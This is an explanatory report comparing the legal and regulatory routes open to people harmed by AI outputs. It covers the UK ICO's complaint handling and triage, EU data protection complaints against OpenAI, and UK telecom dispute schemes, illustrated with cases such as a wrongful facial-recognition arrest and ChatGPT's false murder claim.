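# Remedies for people harmed by AI systems: complaint bodies, tribunals, lawsuits and criminal law compared

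## Harm from AI outputs and the routes to a remedy

Output harm is loss or injury caused by what an artificial intelligence (AI) system says, decides, recommends or generates, such as a false accusation, a refused loan, a wrong debt, a sexual deepfake or a chatbot reply that encourages self-harm. The people affected may never have chosen to deal with the system. They can seek a remedy through a complaint body, a tribunal, a private lawsuit or the criminal law, all of which are older than AI. Courts and complaint bodies have decided few AI cases so far, so much of what is known about how well these routes work comes from disputes over personal data, phone bills and bank accounts.

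Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match. A woman had used a fake ID in a series of bank thefts around Fargo, North Dakota. A West Fargo police investigator ran the ID through facial recognition software, which returned Lipps's social media photo as a possible lead, and a Fargo detective then asked for an arrest warrant. Police arrested Lipps outside her home in July 2025, though she had never been to North Dakota. She left jail on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home and her car. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) summarises her court complaint, which is the source of this account. According to the complaint, part of her detention in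 Tennessee concerned alleged probation violations from an older, unrelated matter, so the defendants may well dispute how much of the six months the match caused.

Lipps sued the city of Fargo and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. The police chief had apologised in March to the community but not to her. Her lawyers had asked for a specific statement that she had no part in the thefts, but they have not received one, according to Ratanpal (2026) in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*.

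### What the victim needs

Lipps wants money and her name cleared, and her lawyer speaks of sending a message to other police departments. No single remedy covers all of that, so it is more useful to sort harms from AI outputs by what would put them right than by the technology behind them.

Some victims mainly need a correction. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder a third. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models in Norway* (2025) reproduces the text. The Vienna privacy organisation noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority under the accuracy rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model. The Irish authority has since taken the lead, and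 noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing it.

Others need a decision reversed. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of an Arkansas algorithm that allotted home-care hours to disabled and elderly people and substantially cut the hours of nearly half the recipients. People in that position need their hours back quickly, because compensation two years later is a poor substitute for help getting out of bed.

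Victims of sexual deepfakes urgently need the images removed, which depends as much on whoever hosts the copies as on whoever made the image. After such images were made of pupils at Westfield High School in New Jersey, school officials suggested that the pictures were gone and no longer circulating, but victims have little means of checking this.

Compensation is the natural remedy for a financial loss, as when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares and he overpaid. It is poorly suited to cases where a chatbot has encouraged a teenager to self-harm. Some victims want the wrongdoer punished, especially when someone has deliberately used an AI tool to humiliate them.

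### The four routes

The details differ by country, but the routes have a common outline in the UK, the EU, the US and Australia.

| Route | Who starts the case | Who pays | Who decides | What they can order | What the complaining side must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint body | The harmed person | Industry or taxpayers; usually free to the complainant | An official or ombudsman | Varies by body: correction, apology, compensation or a fine | A broken rule or unfair treatment; usually on the balance of probabilities |
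| Tribunal | The harmed person | The claimant, through a small fee or none | A tribunal judge or panel | A new decision, or money, often up to a limit | A wrong decision or a broken obligation; balance of probabilities |
| Private lawsuit | The harmed person, alone or in a group | The claimant, or a lawyer who takes a share of any award | A judge, in the US often with a jury | Damages, or an order to act or stop | Usually a legal duty, its breach and a loss that the breach caused; balance of probabilities |
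| Criminal law | Police and prosecutors | The state | A judge or jury | Prison, a fine, sometimes compensation | Every element of the offence, usually including a guilty state of mind; beyond reasonable doubt |

The balance of probabilities, which US lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, means more likely than not. Beyond reasonable doubt is a far stricter standard. The cost column does not show that in England the loser of a lawsuit usually pays much of the winner's legal bill, while in the US each side normally pays its own.

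The two main kinds of complaint body are regulators and ombudsmen, and people often write to the wrong one. A regulator is a public body that enforces rules on a sector. Its staff treat a single complaint mostly as evidence about a company. Enough complaints may lead to an investigation and a fine, but the fine goes to public funds and the complainant usually gets no compensation. An ombudsman is an independent body that decides individual complaints about a person's own loss, free of charge to the complainant. Most ombudsmen cannot fine anyone. If a bank's software wrongly blocks a customer's account, the ombudsman can deal with the charges she ran up, while the regulator can look into whether the software blocks the wrong people in general.

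A body's title doesn't reliably show whether it is a complaint body or a regulator. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman, for example, is a regulator, and it ordered the Finnish police to inform the people affected by their use of the face-search company Clearview AI. Data protection authorities in general fall between the two types, since they must handle each person's complaint and can order a correction, but usually cannot award compensation.

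### Where claims drop out

The table describes what happens to people who reach one of these bodies, but most people who are harmed never do. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided the path from injury to dispute into naming (recognising that an experience has injured you), blaming (holding someone at fault and believing that something could be done) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). In their example, shipyard workers had long taken it for granted that ten years of installing asbestos insulation would leave them short of breath. Before anyone could claim, the workers had to see this as a disease and then hold the employer or the manufacturer responsible. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat argued that most of the attrition happens in these early stages.

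To get a remedy, a person harmed by an AI system must notice the harm, trace it to the system, find the responsible company, complain, persist, win, and collect the money.

Harm from an AI system is hard to notice because each person sees only their own result. Software at the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected more than 200 qualified job applicants because of their age, and each rejection looked ordinary to the applicant. Harm is also hard to trace to an AI system because organisations seldom announce what they use. Pittsburgh ran a predictive policing algorithm from February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, from an academic paper. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require government bodies to disclose their own algorithmic systems. Only 28 had set up independent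 oversight bodies, so in many countries people who do trace the harm have no specialist body to complain to.

Either the developer that built an AI system or the deployer that used it on people may be responsible for the harm, and each can blame the other. Workday, whose software screens job applicants, told a US court that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the decisions. The court rejected that argument, but the case was still going after three years. In Lipps's case, one police department ran the software and another sought the warrant.

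Claimants who persist can wait many years for a remedy. Pi and colleagues count more than fourteen years in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a dispute over an Idaho formula that set disabled people's care budgets. In 2017 the claimants secured a promise of a replacement, which the state had still not fully delivered in 2026.

Claimants need evidence to win, and the other side often holds it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, explain that claimants must show why they need access to a system, which they often can't do without that access. They examined all 24 proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that weighs DNA evidence, and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21. These disputes concern criminal evidence, and US civil courts generally allow wider disclosure, so the ratio doesn't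 apply directly to civil cases. But companies in civil cases can use the reasoning that prevailed in these proceedings, that published descriptions and the developer's own validation studies are sufficient. Those materials may be inadequate, because when a court ordered disclosure of FST, a similar program, an audit found a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt and that nobody could have found in the documentation.

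Even a final ruling does not guarantee payment. Several European authorities have fined Clearview AI, but the company has largely avoided paying by arguing that they have no jurisdiction over it.

The percentages below are invented. They show only how the stages multiply.

| Stage | Invented share who get through | People left of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | 40% | 4,000 |
| Trace it to an AI system | 30% | 1,200 |
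| Find the responsible company | 50% | 600 |
| Complain | 20% | 120 |
| Persist to a decision | 50% | 60 |
| Win | 40% | 24 |
| Get paid | 75% | 18 |

None of these figures is implausible on its own, yet only 18 people in 10,000 receive money, and 9,880 never appear in any complaint records. If the body upheld every complaint it decided, the 18 would rise to 45. If every victim noticed the harm and could trace it to AI, and the percentages at later stages stayed the same, it would rise to 150. Those percentages would probably fall, because people who notice harm unaided tend to have large losses and clear evidence, and the newcomers would complain and win less often. Even so, there is more room for improvement in the early stages.

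### What happens in practice

Nobody has measured all seven stages for AI. The closest study is *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), in which Xiao, Zou and colleagues used a language model to label what happened after each of 1,060 AI incidents and controversies in the public AIAAIC repository. In 54% of them someone acknowledged the harm, and in 47% there was some effort to attribute responsibility. Only 15% involved any remedy for those affected. Compensation came up in 6%, and in 4% a company withdrew the product or feature. The model agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample, so its error rate is larger than the 6% compensation figure, which is an order-of-magnitude estimate at most. The repository also relies on news reports, so it will miss unpublicised settlements and over-represent cases in which publicity had already put pressure on the company.

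Pi and colleagues studied fewer cases more closely. They drew candidates from the AI Incident Database, earlier academic studies and the press, and from 87 kept 43 in which identifiable people made a concrete demand of an identifiable organisation. Three researchers coded each dispute's timeline, the organisation's responses and the outcome. They found six habits of resistance:

- Denying responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, answerable for its own actions.
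- Denying or playing down the harm. An executive at the US National Eating Disorders Association accused a user of fabricating her complaint about its chatbot, and the charity acknowledged the problem only after more evidence came out.
- Restricting who may challenge the system, and where. Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not reach a New York company.
- Defending the algorithm as the better choice, or blaming the staff who used it. After a false facial recognition match led to the arrest of a pregnant woman in Detroit, the police chief put it down to poor investigative work.
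- Keeping the system secret. Idaho called its care-budget formula a trade secret.
- Conceding a little, late. Arkansas restored some individuals' care but resisted an audit of the algorithm.

Organisations usually changed course because of a combination of conditions: the harm was tangible and clearly their doing, a cheap alternative was available, the press was watching, and someone had the power to enforce a result. The UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm met most of these conditions and was withdrawn within the year.

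By a rough count from the study's case list, organisations abandoned the system in 16 of the 43 disputes, and affected people received money or got back what they had lost in seven. Some disputes, such as one over a data centre, were not about an individual's loss, so the second figure somewhat understates how claimants fared. Even so, it looks easier to get a bad system switched off than to get anything for the people it hurt. These disputes were also publicised, often with campaign groups' support, and a lone complainant has less bargaining power.

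### Access, deterrence and redress

Comparing the routes takes three criteria, and each is harder to measure than it sounds.

Access to a route means how many harmed people can use it, which depends on whether they know of it, what it costs, how long and difficult it is, and whether the rules admit them. Ideally, one would measure access by dividing the number of people who use the route by the number harmed, but the number harmed is usually unknown. Surveys can ask a sample of the public about their problems and how they responded, but Fitzgerald and Dickins point out in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* that many injuries people never perceived have no hope of being recorded. A reform can also improve access for the wrong group. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that fee waivers and small claims courts mostly give a further advantage to people who had already reached the point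 of a dispute. In the invented example, a lower fee could help only the 600 who know whom to blame.

Deterrence is how far the prospect of being held to account makes companies and agencies take more care. It depends partly on what a company expects to pay, which is roughly the chance of having to pay times the amount. It is better measured by whether error rates fall after a ruling or a new power to fine, and fall further among the companies exposed to it than among similar companies that are not. Falling complaint numbers are weak evidence, because complaints also fall when customers give up on complaining.

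Redress is what the harmed person gets: money, a correction, a reversed decision, an apology or an order that the company stop. Useful measures are the share of the loss recovered, the time it took, and whether the company did what the complaint body or court ordered. The average share recovered should include people who got nothing. If 10,000 people each lost £1,000 and 18 recovered in full, the average is 100% among those 18, although the company has paid only £18,000 for £10 million of harm.

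Complaint bodies tend to publish a simpler figure, the uphold rate, which is the share of decided complaints that end in the complainant's favour. In the example it is 40%, and it would be the same whether 60 people or 6,000 had received a decision. The rate can also fall when complainants do better. If the company paid 20 of the 24 winning complainants before any ruling, the body would decide the remaining 40 cases and uphold four. The rate would drop to 10%, although the same 24 people would have won, most of them sooner. Strict entry rules raise the rate by keeping doubtful cases out of the count. A token payment also counts the same as a full refund.

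## Complaints to data protection authorities

A data protection authority is the first official body open to many people harmed by an AI system. Any system that accuses, scores or rejects a named person processes personal data, so data protection law applies whatever the technology. Complaining is free, and the complainant does not need to have lost money.

The GDPR, which the UK kept in amended form after Brexit, contains several rights that suit these cases. Companies must keep personal data accurate and correct errors on request, the rule noyb invoked for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Article 22 bars decisions made solely by automated means when they have legal or similarly serious effects, unless a contract, a statute or the person's explicit consent allows them. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement and contest the result. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice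 ruled that an agency that only calculates a credit score is itself making an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. Developers that call their product a mere tool, as Workday did in the US, may struggle to avoid that reasoning in Europe. Since February 2026, the UK has allowed organisations to make such decisions in more situations, provided that they tell the person and allow them to respond, obtain human review and contest the outcome.

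Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, for automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after an Austrian mobile operator refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the company that ran the check had to explain, in intelligible terms, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to that person's data. A complex formula would not be enough, though the company could explain how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. This puts people in a better starting position than the defendants in the TrueAllele cases, where courts usually upheld secrecy.

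Article 22 has a large gap because it is limited to solely automated decisions. If an employer's staff genuinely review a program's recommendation before rejecting an applicant, the applicant has to rely on the general rules about fairness and accuracy.

### From filing to outcome

A complainant normally starts with the organisation itself. In the UK, this step became a statutory procedure on 19 June 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework*, organisations must now acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, then investigate and respond without undue delay. Anyone still dissatisfied can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection authority. In the EU, people can complain to the authority in their own country, but if the company has its European base in another country, that country's authority takes the lead, as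 Ireland's did in Holmen's case.

The ICO's *Data protection framework* lists several possible outcomes for a complaint that the ICO looks into. Staff may just log the complaint, or they may tell the complainant that the organisation appears to have complied. They may tell the organisation to do more, such as hand over data or correct an error, or they may recommend better procedures. They may also take regulatory action, though the ICO warns that it cannot do so for every complaint.

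Most data protection authorities cannot award compensation, so a complainant who wants damages for a breach has to sue. Australia is an exception because its Information Commissioner can declare that a complainant is entitled to compensation. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* describes a man whose Home Office electronic visa account showed an expired student visa and the wrong passport details for almost half a year. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that the Home Office had broken data protection law. The finding came with no compensation, though it might help him in court.

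### The ICO's record

The ICO received 42,315 data protection complaints in 2024/25 and 76,743 in 2025/26, according to its *Performance overview*. The ICO had forecast 45,000 to 55,000 for 2025/26.

| | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 33,753 | 39,721 | 42,315 | 76,743 |
| Answered within 90 days (target 80%) | 65.0% | 84.8% | 30.0% | 27.4% |
| Answered within six months (target 90%) | 97.1% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 69.5% |

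The figures for the earlier years come from the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Data protection complaint handling approach* (2025). The 2025/26 figures come from *The ICO at a turning point*, by Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues.

Demand alone doesn't explain why the share of complaints the ICO answered within 90 days fell from 84.8% to 30.0% in 2024/25, since complaints rose by only 6.5% that year. The ICO also blamed vacancies it couldn't fill. It aimed to be back on target by the end of 2025/26, according to Decision Marketing's *Complaints to the ICO soar as performance takes a hit*, but the backlog nearly doubled. The ICO had 31,321 open cases at the end of March 2026, up from 16,454 a year earlier, and they were on average 124 days old, according to its *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26*. It also finished the year with a £5.5 million surplus, mostly because its income was higher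 than budgeted.

The ICO attributes the growth in complaints to people becoming more aware of their rights, but its own survey gives little support for this, with public awareness of those rights at 16% in both 2024/25 and 2025/26. The combined measure of awareness of the ICO and confidence in its work did rise, from 26% to 29%. Organisations may be breaking the law more often. Generative AI may also make complaints quicker to write, and Baker McKenzie tells its clients to expect more AI-generated ones. The low awareness is bad for access because most people who have this free remedy do not know the rights it is based on.

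Of the cases the ICO completed in 2024/25, 67% ended in advice and no further action, and 33% in informal action. Formal action was too rare to show up in these rounded figures. The ICO notes that some people in the first group had complained too early and that in other cases it saw no breach. The 33% is not the share of complaints upheld, because informal action can mean that an organisation hands over the missing file, or that it receives general advice and the complainant gets nothing.

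The ICO's formal enforcement of the UK GDPR nearly stopped in 2024/25. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, counted two fines and no enforcement notices (legally binding orders to change a practice). Reprimands (formal criticism without a penalty) fell from 31 to nine. The German and Spanish authorities each imposed more than 200 fines. The ICO's enforcement recovered somewhat in 2025/26, with eight fines totalling £32,402,373 and two enforcement notices. Two fines made up 88% of the total: £14.47 million for Reddit over children's data and £14 million for the outsourcing company Capita over a cyber-attack. Other fines were for data security failures at the genetic testing company 23andMe and the password manager LastPass.

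The ICO has opened one investigation directly about AI output, into the generative AI platform Grok. According to Bishop and colleagues, it covers both whether Grok processes personal data lawfully and whether it has adequate safeguards against harmful outputs that use such data. They add that because the ICO is unlikely to assess a complaint for some time, companies facing one have longer to reconsider their compliance and put things right.

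### Triage since February 2026

Until recently the ICO dealt with most complaints in the order in which they arrived. It had no triage team or fixed criteria, so a serious case could wait behind a late reply to a routine request. In February 2026 it introduced a new process:

1. Staff check that the complaint concerns personal data and that no other regulator should handle it.
2. They weigh it against published criteria. Reasons to look closer include a high level of harm, significant effects on vulnerable people or large numbers, a service people cannot avoid using, and a link to the ICO's strategic priorities. Staff are less likely to look closer if the organisation seems to have complied or is already fixing the problem.
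3. If the criteria do not justify more work, staff may record the complaint "for information purposes" without contacting the organisation.
4. Otherwise a case officer weighs the facts, asks both sides for more information if needed, and provides an outcome.
5. A complainant who disagrees can ask for a review, and a reviewing officer replies within 30 calendar days.
6. Separately, the ICO counts complaints about each organisation. Twelve in one month prompt a short review of what it knows about the organisation, but it does not reopen the complaints it has already closed.

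Much depends on how staff grade the harm. The ICO's published scale, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2026), has low, moderate and high levels. One of its examples of moderate harm resembles harm a chatbot can cause. An organisation wrongly records that an employee has a criminal conviction and tells a prospective employer. It corrects the error within a month, but the employee suffers significant stress and fears for their career. The ICO would consider a higher grade if the organisation were slow to correct the record or the employee lost a job because of it.

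On that scale, a single false accusation by a chatbot would probably count as moderate at most if few people saw it and it was soon suppressed. The grade could rise if the company could not remove it. Such a complaint might still qualify for a closer look because it raises a new issue or because AI is one of the ICO's priorities. A rejected job applicant is in a weaker position, since the harm is hard to show without the evidence an investigation might produce.

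The monthly threshold can also miss faulty AI systems used by many organisations. If fifty employers use the same faulty screening software and each attracts one complaint a month, none reaches the threshold of twelve. The developer may not be counted, because applicants would normally complain about the employer. The ICO's consultation had given a lower example threshold of six complaints in two months. In the ICO's *The proposed 'threshold approach'*, 54% of respondents supported its plan for using complaint information and 32% disagreed. Some objectors worried that uninvestigated complaints would give incomplete information.

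In its impact assessment, the ICO compared making no change with three alternatives: new internal guidance, the triage framework, and a stricter version of the framework that would have removed the right to a review from people whose complaints it only logged. It judged the stricter version too risky and chose the framework. It concluded that the benefits were likely to outweigh the costs, but acknowledged that its heavy reliance on qualitative information made this less certain. It estimated that the change would affect up to 55,000 complainants a year. Mishcon de Reya complains that the assessment also fails to estimate how many complaints the ICO would log and never investigate.

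The ICO's online complaint form prompts people to describe the harm they suffered. According to the ICO's *Equality Impact Assessment (EqIA)*, people who complain by letter, email or phone may leave this out, and staff could then assess their complaints differently. Older, disabled and poorer people are more likely to complain in these ways. In response, the ICO created a paper version of the form and told staff to consider the likely harm even when the complainant does not mention it.

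The ICO expected to answer a significantly larger share of complaints on time from April 2026. A notice that staff have logged a complaint presumably counts as an answer, so the share could rise sharply even if no complainant gets more from the ICO than before.

### Disputing the ICO's decision

People have little room to object when the ICO closes their complaint, mainly because of a case brought by Ben Delo. He had asked the payments company Wise for a copy of his personal data and complained to the ICO that Wise had wrongly refused. The ICO told him that Wise had probably complied with the law and that the ICO would do nothing more. Coppel's *The Information Commissioner's discretion to determine complaints* explains that Delo argued the ICO had a legal duty to decide his complaint.

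Delo lost in the High Court and again in the Court of Appeal (*Delo v Information Commissioner*, 2023). The judges held that the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) must receive and consider every complaint, but has broad discretion over whether to investigate further and how far. It may stop once it has formed a view on whether a breach is likely, without deciding whether one occurred. They added that the complaints system is not "a straight alternative to or proxy for a direct claim" against the company complained about.

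Complainants can apply to the First-tier Tribunal under section 166 of the Data Protection Act 2018, but mainly over how the ICO handled the complaint, such as a failure to respond. In *Smith v The Information Commissioner (GDPA)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that the First-tier Tribunal must judge for itself whether the ICO should take further steps, giving weight to the ICO's expertise. Someone who disputes the merits of the ICO's conclusion has to seek judicial review in the High Court, which is slower and far more expensive. Smith's case shows how easily a person without a lawyer can choose the wrong argument. The ICO had overlooked one of his emails, and the tribunal could have ordered it to respond, but he lost because he had challenged the merits instead.

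People can also lose this remedy by missing the deadline. An application must reach the tribunal within 28 days of the date six months after the ICO received the complaint. In April 2026 the First-tier Tribunal (2026) struck out an application it had received that February about a complaint made in May 2020. About 30% of complainants waited more than six months for an answer in 2025/26, so someone still waiting can run out of time to apply, unless the tribunal extends the deadline. People can also complain about poor service by the ICO to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which received 47 such complaints in 2025/26 and upheld none.

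The Good Law Project and Open Rights Group, two UK campaign organisations, are now contesting the triage framework itself. In a letter written for Open Rights Group's director, Jim Killock, the law firm argues that the GDPR requires the ICO to investigate complaints to the extent appropriate, and that sorting them into piles is not investigating. The letter also cites two rulings of the EU Court of Justice. The court held in 2023 that a complaint, unlike a petition, must be capable of effectively protecting the person's rights, and in 2024 that an authority that finds a breach may decline to act only in exceptional cases. The letter argues that the ICO avoids ever finding a breach by logging complaints without examining them.

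According to Good Law Project's *We're challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026), the ICO replied that its preliminary sorting legally counts as an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that complaints were at a record high and that the ICO must focus on those with the greatest risk of harm. As of June 2026, the two groups had threatened court action but not started it, and said they would watch how the ICO applied the framework.

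Both sides can rely on *Delo*. The ruling gives the ICO wide discretion, and the judges accepted that it could stop handling one complaint while using it to inform a wider investigation, which resembles logging. But the ICO had told Delo whether it thought Wise had complied, whereas someone whose complaint is only logged may get no view. The 2023 and 2024 EU rulings came after *Delo* and do not bind UK courts, though the courts generally follow them. In *Smith*, the Upper Tribunal thought the 2024 ruling might influence future judicial reviews. A court could reasonably decide either way. If the campaigners won, the ICO would have to form a view on tens of thousands more complaints, and without more staff everyone would wait longer.

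### What the EU figures measure

According to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), an analysis of official figures for 2018 to 2023, an average of 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities ended in a fine. Slovakia had the highest share, at 6.84%. The share was 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands.

The 1.3% figure is a rough measure of how often authorities punish, and a poor measure of redress. Its denominator includes both complaints and investigations that the authorities opened themselves. Some of the complaints were groundless, some were settled by the company as soon as the authority wrote to it, and some concerned the same practice and could have ended in a single fine. A case can also succeed without a fine if the person wanted an error corrected. noyb, which itself litigates against the authorities, contrasts the figure with Spain's 3.7 million speeding tickets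 in 2022, but speed cameras both detect the offence and record it.

Comparisons between countries are even less reliable because authorities do not count the same things. *The right to lodge a data protection complaint* (2022), a study of national procedures hosted by the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, found wide differences in how people file complaints and in what authorities count as a complaint. An authority that classes minor grievances as enquiries will appear to issue more fines per complaint.

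The authorities mainly blame a lack of resources. For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 of their representatives across all 27 member states. Many said that they lacked staff and money, and that the volume of complaints, some of them trivial, left little time for their own investigations. These officials were describing their own performance, but the British figures suggest the pressure is real. noyb replies that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. A few large cases also dominate the total value of fines. Ireland imposed fines in only 0.26% of its cases, but they totalled an average of €476 million a year because most big technology companies have their European base there. noyb attributes €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in EU fines over the period to its own litigation, so the largest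 penalties depended heavily on one well-organised complainant.

EU complainants have one clear advantage over British ones. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that national courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint, including its merits, whereas a British complainant would have to persuade the High Court that the ICO had acted unlawfully.

### Complaints against OpenAI

noyb has brought two complaints over false statements by ChatGPT. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024 for a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot kept getting wrong. OpenAI told him that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything else about him too. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which began handling it in September 2024 and said in March 2025 that it was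 still doing so.

Holmen's complaint followed in March 2025. By then OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot no longer accused him of murder. noyb argued that this was not enough, because the false information might remain inside the model. Neither man has yet received a decision from the Irish authority.

Both cases depend on what correcting an AI model means. A bank can edit the line in its database that records a missed payment, but a language model generates each answer from billions of numerical weights, and developers cannot reliably find and change the ones behind a particular falsehood. OpenAI can filter outputs, supply accurate text for the model to draw on, or retrain the model at great expense. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that the models themselves contain no personal data, so people's rights apply only to inputs and outputs. But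 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that December that whether a model contains personal data must be judged case by case. If the Irish authority follows Hamburg, it could require OpenAI to stop the false output but could not order the change to the model that noyb also wants.

A warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes is probably not a sufficient defence against a complaint about inaccurate personal data. A task force of the European Data Protection Board concluded in May 2024 that such warnings help users avoid misreading the output but do not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule.

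The Italian authority acted on its own initiative and much faster. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had published more information about its use of personal data, let people object to their data being used in training and added an age check. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, told people too little, failed to report a data breach and lacked proper age verification. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

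The Court of Rome suspended the Italian data protection authority's fine against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, which leaves the authority only an appeal on points of law to the Court of Cassation. The changes that OpenAI made in April 2023 to return to the Italian market did not depend on the fine.

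## Dispute schemes for phone and internet customers

The UK's two dispute schemes for phone and internet customers can order a company to compensate a complainant, which the ICO cannot do. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, requires every company that sells these services to households or small businesses to join a scheme it has approved. The company chooses either the Communications Ombudsman or the Communications and Internet Services Adjudication Scheme (CISAS). It pays for the cases its customers bring, and customers pay nothing. A decision binds the company if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still sue.

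In the year to June 2024, the Communications Ombudsman accepted 33,000 cases and CISAS accepted 5,006, according to Ofcom's *Review of ADR in the telecoms sector* (2025). ADR, or alternative dispute resolution, means settling disputes outside court. The cases concern matters such as bills, faults, contracts, mis-selling and poor customer service. The schemes do not judge whether a price is fair, or whether someone committed fraud or broke data protection law.

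### From complaint to award

Ofcom commissioned the research company Jigsaw to follow 77 people through the schemes in 2024. Jigsaw's *Understanding the Alternative Dispute Resolution (ADR) Process* (2024) describes a customer, referred to as Sara, who lost her broadband service and her discount when she moved house. Her provider refused to let her cancel, charged her a higher price and sent debt collectors to her home.

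A customer like Sara has to complain to the provider first. If the provider decides to do nothing more, it must send her a "deadlock" letter, and she can go to the scheme at once. Otherwise she has to wait until the complaint has been open for six weeks, or eight under the rules before April 2026. At that point the provider must write to tell her that the scheme exists, that it is free and independent, and how to contact it.

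The customer then applies, usually online, with a statement, her evidence and the remedy she wants. Staff at the Communications Ombudsman phone applicants to discuss the case, while CISAS works through its website. The provider can object that the case falls outside the scheme's rules, or offer a settlement. Sara's provider offered to cancel her debt. She thought she might deserve compensation too, but accepted because she was desperate to be rid of the debt collectors. At least 20 of the 77 participants settled early. Most were happy with the offer, but some took less than they believed was fair to get the matter over with.

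If the two sides don't settle, each can comment on the other's evidence and a caseworker decides. The scheme can order an apology, a repair, a refund or compensation, and can add a payment for distress and inconvenience. Participants had read that awards could reach £10,000, but most received less than £200. The customer has 28 days to accept the decision, and the provider then has 28 days to carry it out. The Communications Ombudsman lets either side appeal if there is new evidence or a factual error that matters to the result, but CISAS allows no appeal.

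Even under the new rule, a case can take 20 weeks if everyone uses their full time: six weeks with the provider, six with the scheme, four for the customer to accept and four for the provider to act.

### Why Ofcom cut the wait

The six largest providers resolved 79% of complaints within a week and 94% within six weeks, according to Ofcom data for January 2022 to January 2024. About 700,000 customers still had an open complaint at six weeks. Only about 19% of them had it resolved or received a deadlock letter by week eight, which left about 570,000 with neither.

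Most of Jigsaw's participants thought four weeks or less would be fair. Ofcom rejected a four-week limit. Of the 1.4 million complaints still open after four weeks, providers resolved or referred half within the next two weeks, whereas a scheme would typically take six to eight weeks. BT Group had resolved 97% of its complaints by week four and Virgin Media O2 54%. In arguing against four weeks, Ofcom assumes the slower companies would stay as slow, although it also expects a shorter limit to make them faster.

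Ofcom estimated that a six-week limit would cost the six providers about £3.5 million a year, adding 2.2% to what they already spent on handling complaints. If they passed all of it on, the average household would pay 11p more a year. The cost is low partly because few eligible customers go to a scheme. The estimate omits the one-off cost of changing procedures and retraining staff, and Ofcom could not predict whether more customers would use the schemes if they could do so sooner.

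Ofcom (2025) confirmed the change in July 2025, and it applies to complaints made from 8 April 2026. In its *Statement* (2025), Ofcom also re-approved both schemes and set them stricter performance targets.

### How well the schemes decide

Jigsaw recruited participants between March and May 2024 and surveyed them at the start and end. It also asked them to keep a WhatsApp diary of their dealings with the scheme and interviewed 20 of them. Most found the process helpful and easy to follow. But all the participants were volunteers who had already reached a scheme, and about a third had used an ombudsman before. The study therefore offers little evidence about people who gave up earlier.

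The participants' main grievance was the burden of proof. Some spent hours looking for old emails and call records that they believed the provider already had. A disabled man who worked from home, whom Jigsaw calls Peter, said that his backup broadband equipment had failed repeatedly. The caseworker relied on the provider's records, which showed one failure, and Peter lost. He took the case to the small claims court.

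Ofcom also commissioned Lucerna's *Alternative Dispute Resolution (ADR) case review* (2024), for which two directors of the consultancy read 202 case files from the six months to April 2024. They scored each file on 25 criteria, from 0 (no concerns) to 3 (significant concerns). The schemes picked the files at random within categories set by Lucerna. Lucerna deliberately included difficult subjects, such as damaged credit records and intermittent faults, so these cases were probably harder than the schemes' usual ones.

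| | Communications Ombudsman | CISAS |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 106 | 96 |
| Files that raised no concerns | 79% | 82% |
| Files that raised significant concerns | 5% | 2% |
| Average time from acceptance to decision | 27 days | 41 days |
| Average time from acceptance until the provider carried out the remedy | 45 days | 68 days |
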